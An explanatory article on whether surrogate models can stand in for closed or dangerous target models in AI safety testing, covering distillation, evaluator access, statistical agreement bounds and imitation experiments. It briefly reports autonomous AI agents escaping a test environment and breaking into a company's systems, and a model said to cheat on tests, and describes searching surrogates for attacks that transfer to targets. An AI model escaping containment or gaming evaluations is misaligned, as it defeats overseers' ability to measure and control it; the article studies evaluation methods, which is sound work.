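# Can behaviorally equivalent surrogate models stand in for the real model in safety evaluations?

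## What is a surrogate model, and why test one instead of the real model?

In AI safety testing, a surrogate model is one that evaluators test in place of the model they want to know about, usually because the real model is closed, expensive, unreleased or dangerous. Testing a surrogate assumes that if two models behave alike in the cases someone has compared, they also behave alike in other cases.

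An outside auditor might want to know why GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, answers yes-or-no questions about a short passage the way it does. The auditor can send GPT-4o text and read its replies, but cannot inspect the computation that produces them. Qwen 2.5-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives similar answers to such questions and is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. So the auditor studies Qwen's computation instead and reports the findings as findings about GPT-4o. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this pair in *Surrogate Fidelity* and call the difficulty with this approach the "surrogate problem". They found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the text led to it.

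In this case, GPT-4o is the target model, the one the auditor wants to make a claim about, and Qwen is the surrogate model. The auditor wants to learn a disposition of the target, which is what it would do under given conditions, whether or not anyone has tried them. Safety claims are mostly about dispositions, since users will send a deployed model inputs that no tester thought of. Many of those inputs will be off-distribution, meaning the source of the test or training inputs rarely or never produces them. For instance, a benchmark of English exam questions contains no Portuguese contracts with instructions hidden in the footnotes.

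### How language models produce text, and how developers copy them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score (a logit) for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to make it favor some behavior, such as declining harmful requests.

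Distillation is training in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In logit distillation the student has access to the teacher's full probabilities at each position, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities. The usual measure of that gap is the KL divergence. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ),

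where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(1.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.25), or about 0.23. Anyone who compares only the likeliest answer will see no difference, because it is "yes" for both. Over many draws, though, the student answers "no" four times as often.

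Logit distillation is rarely possible with a closed teacher. As *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains, it needs the teacher's full next-token probabilities and a shared way of splitting text into tokens, and the strongest closed models usually offer neither. That leaves sequence distillation, in which the teacher writes answers and the developers fine-tune the student on them. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to copy a proprietary model.

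### What stands between evaluators and the target

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the log-probabilities of output tokens, and sometimes permission to fine-tune. White-box access covers the whole model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes) and its gradients (how the output would change if each weight changed). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide whether to grant even that.

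Companies cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons for limiting access to their models, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. These concerns have some basis. Outsiders with only an API, the interface through which programs query a model, have reverse-engineered features of models, extracted training data and distilled copies. Log-probabilities reveal even more, since an analyst can infer parts of a model's architecture from them. Several developers no longer supply them. Chlenski and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family expose none. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, shows the error message that a request for them returns. On Google's forum, a user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return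 no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

Another reason to test a surrogate is that the real model may be too dangerous to make available. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was an internal prototype, which OpenAI has since "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access, Fortune (2026) reported. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

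Time and staff for testing the real model are limited. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Deeper access also takes up the time of company employees, who have to set up safeguards and supervise the evaluators. Some evaluators get no access before release and can test only the commercial product, whose filters may hide what the underlying model can do.

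The cost of testing the real model depends on how many queries the test needs. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists the company's most capable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, one query costs 8.4 cents. A benchmark of 100,000 such prompts costs $8,400, which a funded institute can afford, but an automated search for attacks that tries 100 variants of each prompt costs $840,000. If the same search is run on an open model, the tester pays only for computing time.

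Even evaluators with good access face some of these limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), but all of this came through an API and under a non-disclosure agreement.

### Three kinds of surrogate

An imitation model is a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. It suits an evaluator who can query the target freely but sees only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-14B on text from GPT-5-Chat, and an automatic grader rated its chat answers comparable to GPT-5-Chat's. The main use of imitation models is red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. An evaluator who owns the surrogate has its gradients and can search for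 attacks on it without limit, then try the successful ones on the target. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's behavior matches the target's, including its mistakes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks carry over more often from a surrogate with high fidelity than from one that only performs well at the same task.

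Evaluators also build surrogates to explain a target model, and these need not be language models. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026), researchers prompted a language model with many simulated medical scenarios and fitted a prediction model to its answers. This revealed biases and errors in what the language model had learned.

Independently trained models agree with the target without having been fitted to it, presumably because developers train on similar text for similar purposes. The auditor's Qwen is one example. Such a model is useful when the evaluator needs something the target's API doesn't provide, such as activations for an explanation or token probabilities for monitoring. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that uses Qwen2-0.5B, a very small open model, to score writing from six much larger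 models, four of them closed. The detector's AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, differed by only 3 to 7 points between closed and open models. But this requires only a weak resemblance between the surrogate and the target, because the detector needs a model that can judge how predictable a text is, and any competent language model can do that. The detector's success is no evidence that Qwen2-0.5B would refuse the same requests as the larger models.

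Relatives share a developer and much of their training with the target. They include earlier releases, checkpoints saved partway through training, and "helpful-only" versions that were never trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators use relatives when the target is unfinished or its safeguards interfere with testing. Their main use is capability elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. If a helpful-only version fails at a dangerous task, the cause is a lack of ability or poor prompting rather than refusal. Earlier releases can also supply test material. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes OpenAI's "deployment simulation", in which the new model answers real chats that users had with its predecessor.

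An evaluator may unintentionally test a related model instead of the real one. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers can change a model considerably in the weeks before release, so that the version tested differs from the one the public gets. Europe's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also allows one model to stand in for another. A company may skip independent outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To show this, it needs comparable benchmark scores and similar characteristics, such as architecture.

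### Four grades of equivalence

Whether comparable scores are enough depends on what "equivalent" means. Suppose an evaluator sends a target and a surrogate 1,000 requests in English for help making a dangerous chemical, and both models decline every time. The evaluator then sends the same request in Basque. The surrogate declines, but the target explains the synthesis. The evaluator could mean at least four things by asking whether these two models are behaviorally equivalent.

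The weakest form of behavioral equivalence is agreement on a finite test set. The two models gave matching answers to those 1,000 questions, and that remains true after the Basque question, but it implies nothing about their answers to any other input.

Agreement on a distribution of inputs is more informative. Jagielski and colleagues define it as the probability that two models match on an input drawn from a distribution D, given a rule for what counts as a match. An evaluator can estimate this probability by testing both models on questions drawn independently from D. If the models disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 1,000 draws is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.3%. A thousand matches therefore rule out a disagreement rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic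 to harm rates and finds that 299 harmless responses are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. But at ten million requests a day, a disagreement rate of 0.3% would still mean 30,000 disagreements daily. The bound also applies only to D, so if D contains only English questions, the models could disagree more often on Basque ones.

The matching rule matters as much as the distribution. *Marich* (2023) replaces agreement on labels with the KL divergence between the models' predictions, which would expose the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 in the earlier example. A surrogate can also match the target on one measure before it matches on the one being audited. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a small surrogate to copy a hate-speech classifier for a fairness audit of the classifier's accuracy gap between groups. The surrogate scored individual texts much as the target did after a few hundred queries,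 but it reproduced the accuracy gap only after roughly 500 to 750.

Agreement on all possible inputs, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, is far stricter. The Basque question alone is enough to disprove it. Proving it is much harder, because two networks may differ on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues construct a class of two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, for which someone who can only query the network needs on the order of v^k queries to recover the function, where v is the number of values each input can take. With 30 neurons and the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image pixel, that is about 10^24 queries. Even with both sets of weights, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. These are worst cases, built to be difficult, and real pairs of models may be easier to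 compare. Still, testing is unlikely to establish that two large language models are functionally equivalent.

Agreement after interventions goes further still, because it concerns changes to the models themselves. Fine-tuning is such a change, but deleting a sentence from a prompt only produces another input. Jagielski and colleagues point out that multiplying the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number, and dividing the weights leading out by the same number, leaves a network's behavior exactly as it was. For example, suppose two networks of one neuron each multiply a positive input by a first weight and then by a second. Network A has weights 1 and 1, network B has 10 and 0.1, and both return every positive input unchanged. Suppose each is then fine-tuned for one step of gradient descent on the same example (input 1, desired output 2), with half the squared error as the loss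 and a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other. Both of A's weights go to 1.01, so A returns 1.02 and has barely moved toward the desired output. B's second weight doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so B returns 2.00, as desired.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a surrogate to learn what fine-tuning would bring out in the target relies on this last kind of agreement. No amount of querying the original target can establish it, because inputs and outputs can at best narrow the target down to the class of networks that compute the same function, and A and B are both in that class.

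## How closely do imitation models match the models they copy?

An imitation model can match its target closely on one measure and poorly on another. Researchers have compared the style of the models' answers, their correctness, how often the two models give the same answer, and how each responds to harmful requests.

### Style and knowledge

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put their copy's quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by building their own copies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT answers gathered from the web, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted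 on the site ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On tests of knowledge, however, the copies did much worse than ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Fine-tuning lowered the larger LLaMA's score from 20% to 15% and the smaller one's from 17% to 10%. The copies also did no better than their starting models on exam questions and programming. Training on more ChatGPT text did not help, but using a larger starting model did.

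The crowd workers had largely rewarded style. When ChatGPT's answer to a prompt contained a list, LLaMA's answer contained one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT answer to each prompt matched the first 83% of the time, so on this measure the copy resembled ChatGPT almost as closely as ChatGPT resembles itself. Comparisons of models that sample their words at random need this kind of baseline, because even the target would not score 100% against itself.

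In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT and its copy how a newer machine learning method improves on an older one. Both answered with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the copy's was wrong throughout and just as confident. Crowd workers without expertise or much time easily miss such errors. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. Approval from an automatic grader, such as the one that rated a Qwen copy comparable to GPT-5-Chat, is therefore weak evidence that a copy matches its target's knowledge.

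Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap to the starting model. A language model gains most of its knowledge in its first round of training, on roughly a thousand times more text than the imitation data contained. Fine-tuning mostly changes how the model presents that knowledge. Today's open models have far more knowledge than LLaMA had, so the size of the gap measured in 2023 is out of date, but the same problem arises wherever the target has knowledge that the starting model lacks.

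Copying ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and fine-tuned the larger LLaMA on those alone. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31%. This is encouraging for an evaluator who needs a surrogate for one kind of task, but the score counts correct answers, and a copy can become more accurate without making the same mistakes as its target. If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may give the same answer to all 100 or to as few as 60.

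### Agreement on individual answers

A lack of knowledge or capacity can't explain all of the mismatch. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could in principle have copied its teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. The students also had the advantage of training on their teachers' logits.

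On an easy task, recognizing handwritten digits with a very small network, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. When the teacher was a group of five networks whose predictions were averaged, the best student matched it on 86% of test images. Agreement was similarly low when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive.

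The mismatch seems to have arisen mainly because training never found weights that matched the teacher's behavior, since the students disagreed with the teacher even on the images used to train them. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000, which is far more passes than developers normally use. More varied training images raised agreement only slightly, which suggests that having too few images, or the wrong ones, was not the main cause.

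Stanton and colleagues then mixed the teacher's final weights into the student's random starting weights. With a mix of 25% teacher and 75% random, training still settled on a poor solution. With 37.5% teacher, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. A good solution therefore existed, but training couldn't reach it from starting weights too far from the teacher's. This is why they attribute most of the mismatch between student and teacher to optimization, the process of searching for good weights.

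A larger training set raised agreement on new images but lowered it on the training images, because the student had more to match. An evaluator therefore can't count on more queries alone to produce a faithful copy.

It's less clear how far this applies to language models. The students in these experiments mostly started from random weights, while an imitation model starts from an open model that has already learned a lot from similar text. But an outsider copying a closed model doesn't have its weights and usually can't see its output probabilities. A developer that starts from an earlier checkpoint of the target may be able to make a much closer copy.

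The experiments also show why a high agreement figure can mislead. Suppose three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The middle model agrees with the strongest more often only because it is right more often. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues trained additional students on a different teacher and measured how often they agreed with the original teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own students did. An auditor who reports 85% agreement between a surrogate and a target should therefore also report the agreement between the target and an unrelated model of similar accuracy.

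### Does a better student agree more with its teacher?

Developers usually judge distillation by the student's accuracy, but the evidence is mixed on whether accuracy also indicates fidelity to the teacher. A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if the two disagree on some inputs. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a single network into another with the same architecture, the student's accuracy fell as its agreement with the teacher rose.

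In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical student models on varying amounts of data. Both students in a pair saw the same examples, but one learned from the teacher's probabilities (distillation) and the other from the correct labels. Across dataset sizes, the more distillation raised a student's agreement with its teacher, the more it raised the student's accuracy. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, the student that learned from labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and distillation added 25.5 points. With all the data, the student that learned from labels reached 74.4%, and distillation added 2.1 points. Agreement with the teacher was below 100% in every case.

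The two results are probably compatible. With little data, the teacher's outputs provide much information that the student could not learn alone, so matching the teacher more closely makes the student more accurate. When the full data is available, the student could learn about as much without the teacher, and a closer match also reproduces more of the teacher's mistakes.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that the gains shrank when they trained students on only the teacher's top answer instead of its probabilities. Anyone copying a closed model from text alone has similarly limited information. Internally, distilled students represented images more like the teacher than students trained on labels did, but they often represented text less like the teacher.

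In language models, how much a student improves seems largely unrelated to how closely it agrees with its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. They measured agreement by how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and "reasoning fidelity" by how much the wording of their written reasoning overlapped. On two sets of simple arithmetic problems, agreement between small Qwen students and a much larger Qwen teacher reached 89.1% and 94.5%.

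Across 14 tasks with definite answers, the correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance ranged from −0.63 to 0.21, where 0 means no relationship. Only two were clearly different from zero, and both were negative. "Performance" here appears to mean the improvement from distillation, since raw accuracy could hardly fall as agreement with a mostly correct teacher rose. Overlap in reasoning did not predict performance any better. A student can therefore improve through distillation without adopting the teacher's way of solving problems, which matters to an evaluator who wants to read the surrogate's reasoning in place of the target's.

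### Refusals and unsafe answers

Safety evaluators often want a surrogate that refuses what the target refuses, and the ChatGPT copies moved in that direction. Gudibande and colleagues gave the copies prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and found that their output became less toxic as the imitation data grew, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. But the same copies got worse at answering factual questions, even though they wrote like ChatGPT and became less toxic.

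In a medical experiment, safety changed in the other direction. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied Meditron-7B, an open medical model that they queried as if it were closed. For about $12, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on Meditron's answers to 25,000 ordinary medical questions. They then gave Meditron, the unmodified LLaMA-3 and the copy 50 handwritten harmful prompts, such as a request for help forging a medical license, and 5,000 more generated by a language model. A separate model, LLaMA Guard, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

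| Model | Substantive answers instead of refusals (50 prompts) | Unsafe answers (50 prompts) | Unsafe answers (5,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (target) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B (starting model) | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The starting model alone does not account for the copy's behavior. On the larger set of prompts, the target and the starting model were unsafe about equally often, and the copy exceeded both by more than 16 points. On the smaller set, Jahan and Sun's counts of how often each pair of models received the same label show that the copy gave unsafe answers to all 33 prompts on which the target, Meditron, did, to 2 on which only the starting model did, and to 8 on which neither did. Most of the copy's unsafe answers were therefore to prompts on which the target was also unsafe, but fine-tuning added some on which neither model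 had been.

The experiment can't show whether copying Meditron in particular was responsible, because it had no control in which the same LLaMA-3 learned from harmless medical answers from another source. The starting model refused only about a fifth of the harmful prompts, and training on thousands of direct answers to ordinary questions may simply have made it more likely to answer anything. ChatGPT's shared conversations, by contrast, presumably contained refusals for the copies to learn from.

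Whether the copy more closely resembles Meditron or the starting model also depends on the measure. Its safety labels matched Meditron's on 40 of the 50 prompts and the starting model's on only 28, but its refusal rate was much closer to the starting model's. The two measures are hard to reconcile for Meditron itself, which gave substantive answers to only 7 prompts but received 33 unsafe labels. LLaMA Guard must therefore have flagged at least 26 answers that the researchers counted as refusals, so the absolute rates may be unreliable.

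Jahan and Sun's figures give little support for their claim that the copy is highly faithful on harmless questions. They used BERTScore, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning. The copy scored 0.42 against Meditron, while the unmodified starting model scored 0.50. The copy was most similar to its starting model, at 0.54, but the paper's discussion mistakenly presents this figure as the copy's similarity to Meditron.

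In a further experiment, raising the number of training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 barely changed BERTScore, from 0.5366 to 0.5370, while the unsafe rate rose from 76% to 86%. On 50 prompts that is a difference of five answers, which could easily be chance, and the main copy, trained on 25,000 examples, also had an unsafe rate of 86%. The rise is therefore weak evidence that closer imitation makes a copy less safe. But an evaluator who looked only at BERTScore could not have told how unsafe any of these copies were. Such a score would also miss hidden traits that a student model picks up from unrelated text, and hidden capabilities that the student fails to pick up.

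Distillation can move different safety behaviors in opposite directions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested four models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers. They compared these with instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, from the same Qwen and Llama families. The figures below are group averages, except those for refusals of harmful requests, which come from a summary comparison.

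| Behavior | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Refused short, harmless moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Refused harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Refused questions about events after training | 24.52% | 8.15% |
| Gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Leaked personal data despite examples of refusal | 22.36% | 5.12% |

The harmless questions asked whether some everyday action was wrong. The distilled models refused many more of these and far fewer of the harmful requests, so combining both into a single "refusal rate" would have hidden most of the change. The average covers distilled models ranging from 15.7% to 49.8%.

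These results show that a distilled model can behave very differently from an instruction-tuned model in the same family, so an evaluator can't assume that either one will stand in for the other. They don't show how closely a distilled model matches its teacher, R1, because Kini and colleagues did not test R1, which may have similar habits.

KL divergence is a stricter measure of similarity, but it shows only that two models differ, not whether one refuses more or less than the other. Kini and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between the smallest distilled model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. It was about 27 on the harmless moral questions, where refusals had gone from none to 49.8%, and about 357 on prompts that invite toxic text, where the average toxicity score had risen from 12% to 23%. Part of the gap may be due to length, since the divergence is summed over every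 token in an answer and the toxicity prompts asked for about 150 words. An evaluator who wants to use a surrogate's refusals in place of the target's has to compare the two models' refusals directly, on the kinds of request that the safety claim covers.

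## When does agreement on tested inputs carry over to other inputs?

Comparing two models' refusals gives direct evidence of how they respond to the tested requests. A safety claim also covers untested requests, so an evaluator needs a reason to expect the models to keep agreeing. Statistics provides that reason when the new requests come from the same source as the tested ones. The guarantee weakens as the source changes, and it disappears for requests that the test source never produces.

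### Sampling from one source

The earlier calculation for 1,000 matches works for any number of independent draws. If the target and the surrogate match on all n inputs drawn from a distribution D, their disagreement rate on D is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, for a small disagreement rate p, the chance of n matches is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3.

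If the surrogate and target match on all 10,000 draws, the upper bound on their disagreement rate falls to 0.03%. They could still disagree on 3,000 of 10 million uses at that rate. The bound doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are, so all 3,000 could be dangerous requests that the surrogate refuses and the target answers. A single mismatch among the 10,000 draws would raise the bound to about 0.047%.

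The same formula can be solved for the number of queries needed to find a rare fault. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a behavior that appears on one input in 1,000. An evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to find it, 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

This reasoning assumes that test prompts are drawn independently, and common testing practices violate that assumption. Evaluators often generate prompts by filling in templates. If 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and the models either agree on every prompt from a template or disagree on every one, the test amounts to 100 draws and the bound on the disagreement rate is 3%.

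Choosing the best of several surrogates also weakens the bound. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 candidates, each of which disagrees with the target on 0.03% of inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of matching the target on all 10,000 draws, so if their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one does so by luck. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which changes the bound from 3/n to about 6/n.

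### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Users rarely send the same mix of inputs as testers. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ w · P(x) for every x. The disagreement rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x) over the inputs on which the models disagree, and the rate in testing is the sum of P(x) over the same inputs. The deployment rate is therefore at most w times the testing rate, so a bound of 3/n on the testing rate gives a bound of w · 3/n on the deployment rate.

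With w = 100, ten thousand matches only guarantee a disagreement rate below 3%, or up to 300,000 disagreements in 10 million uses. Getting the bound back to 0.03% would take a million matches.

This is a worst case, in which all the disagreements are on inputs that become more common, but it is easy to come close to it. Suppose that Basque requests make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 1 in 100 deployment inputs, and that the models disagree on every Basque request and on nothing else. A test of 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of including no Basque requests, in which case the evaluator records perfect agreement. In deployment, the models disagree on 1% of requests, or 100,000 in 10 million.

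In practice, nobody can calculate w prompt by prompt, because almost every long prompt is unique. An evaluator can instead sort inputs into groups, such as languages or topics, and assume that the prompts within each group stay much the same. Then w is the largest ratio between a group's share of deployment and its share of testing. Sampling each group separately is better still. If the surrogate matches the real model on 3,000 sampled Basque prompts, that bounds the disagreement rate on Basque at 0.1%, however common Basque later becomes. However, the evaluator can only do this for groups they think to test.

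A better statistical method would not get around the problem. Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one that respond identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. These make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. An evaluator draws m test inputs, looks at the answers and estimates how much harm the model will do on average in deployment. If L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, then for at least one of the two models the expected error of any estimate is at least

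(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

For example, suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, L is 1, and the evaluator makes 1,000 queries. The expected error is then at least 4.5 percentage points, when the real difference between the two models is 20 points. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The argument also applies to a surrogate that matches the target everywhere except on the triggers.

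Evaluators can also choose each query in light of earlier answers, as red-teamers do. This helps if the triggers have something in common, such as a language or a topic, because one odd answer then helps evaluators find others. Srivastava shows that it doesn't help if the triggers are scattered among the possible inputs as if at random, because m queries then find one with probability at most mε, whatever the strategy.

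If testing gives some deployment inputs a probability of zero, no value of w is large enough, so there is no bound. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a very small artificial language. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". Every such string follows two rules: it has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training or test data. The model still has to continue it, and can follow the first rule by adding two b's.

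The transformer followed that rule on 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra training signal that encouraged rule-following in one and discouraged it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary test strings, so testing on those strings could not have told them apart. Yet they differed widely in how often they followed the rule on the impossible prompts.

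The 43.7% is also mildly encouraging, because the network scored zero before training. Nothing in the training data rewarded the model for following one rule after a prompt had broken the other, but it often did so. Models with similar architectures and training data may therefore behave alike on strange inputs more often than the absence of a bound would suggest. Evaluators would need experiments to establish this, because it would depend on how such networks learn.

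This problem also arises with inputs that are possible but rare. Reizinger and colleagues show this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified mathematical model of text, they take a distribution that has this ability and construct another that lacks it, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence between the two. Prompts with many worked examples are so rare in this model that changing the answers to them adds almost nothing to the average divergence. An evaluator who relied on that average would miss the loss of an ability that people use every day.

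### Models that differ only in their random seed

Experiments can measure how often models that agree on ordinary inputs disagree on others. The best-controlled experiments compare models that share their architecture, data and training procedure and differ only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. These models are more alike than a surrogate and its target usually are.

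In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. In many comparisons at Google, they gave such models stress tests, which use inputs of a different kind.

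In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier. On ordinary photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Pairs of copies gave different answers to the same picture 24.5% of the time on ordinary photographs and 50.9% of the time on photographs of the same 113 kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Part of this rise reflects lower accuracy, since the copies got only about a quarter of the unusual photographs right and two copies that are both wrong can still give different answers.

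Another experiment used BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 separate times. All 100 resulting models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how far a model relied on gender stereotypes by correlating its tendency to link "she" or "he" to a profession with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and a model's accuracy barely predicted where it fell in that range.

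D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 BERT models a dozen stress tests on whether one sentence follows from another, with complications such as spelling mistakes or added negations. A model's rank on one test was usually only weakly related to its rank on the others, except where two tests probed the same weakness. An evaluator who shows that a surrogate matches the target on misspelled requests has therefore learned little about whether it matches on requests with other complications.

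These models are small and old, but recent work has found the same pattern in newer ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on speech language models, which take spoken input, adapted with six different seeds. On test recordings like those used in training, the best and worst models differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, the best and worst differed by 8.57 points. All six models started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the training examples and the random choice of neurons to switch off during training.

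Seeds affect safety measurements too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on the same data with the same settings, using five seeds for each setup. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Randomness in how the models generated answers may explain some of that gap. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, however, so results from one seed would have predicted the direction of the change for another seed but not its size.

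Larger language models may be more consistent across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked the average KL divergence between models that differed only in their seed. After an initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then quickly less alike. All but the smaller models then slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The models converged more reliably on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. An average over all tokens could therefore show close agreement while two models still differ on the technical terms that matter in a dangerous request.

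An evaluator with only one surrogate can't tell whether it is typical of its kind. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 additional versions of small language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, and identified some runs as outliers. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating a stress-test result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method. A result from a surrogate needs the same caution until someone runs the same stress test on the target.

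### Do similar outputs imply similar internals?

An evaluator would have a better reason to expect two models to agree on new inputs if the models computed their answers in the same way. One theorem connects models' outputs to their internals, but only under strict conditions.

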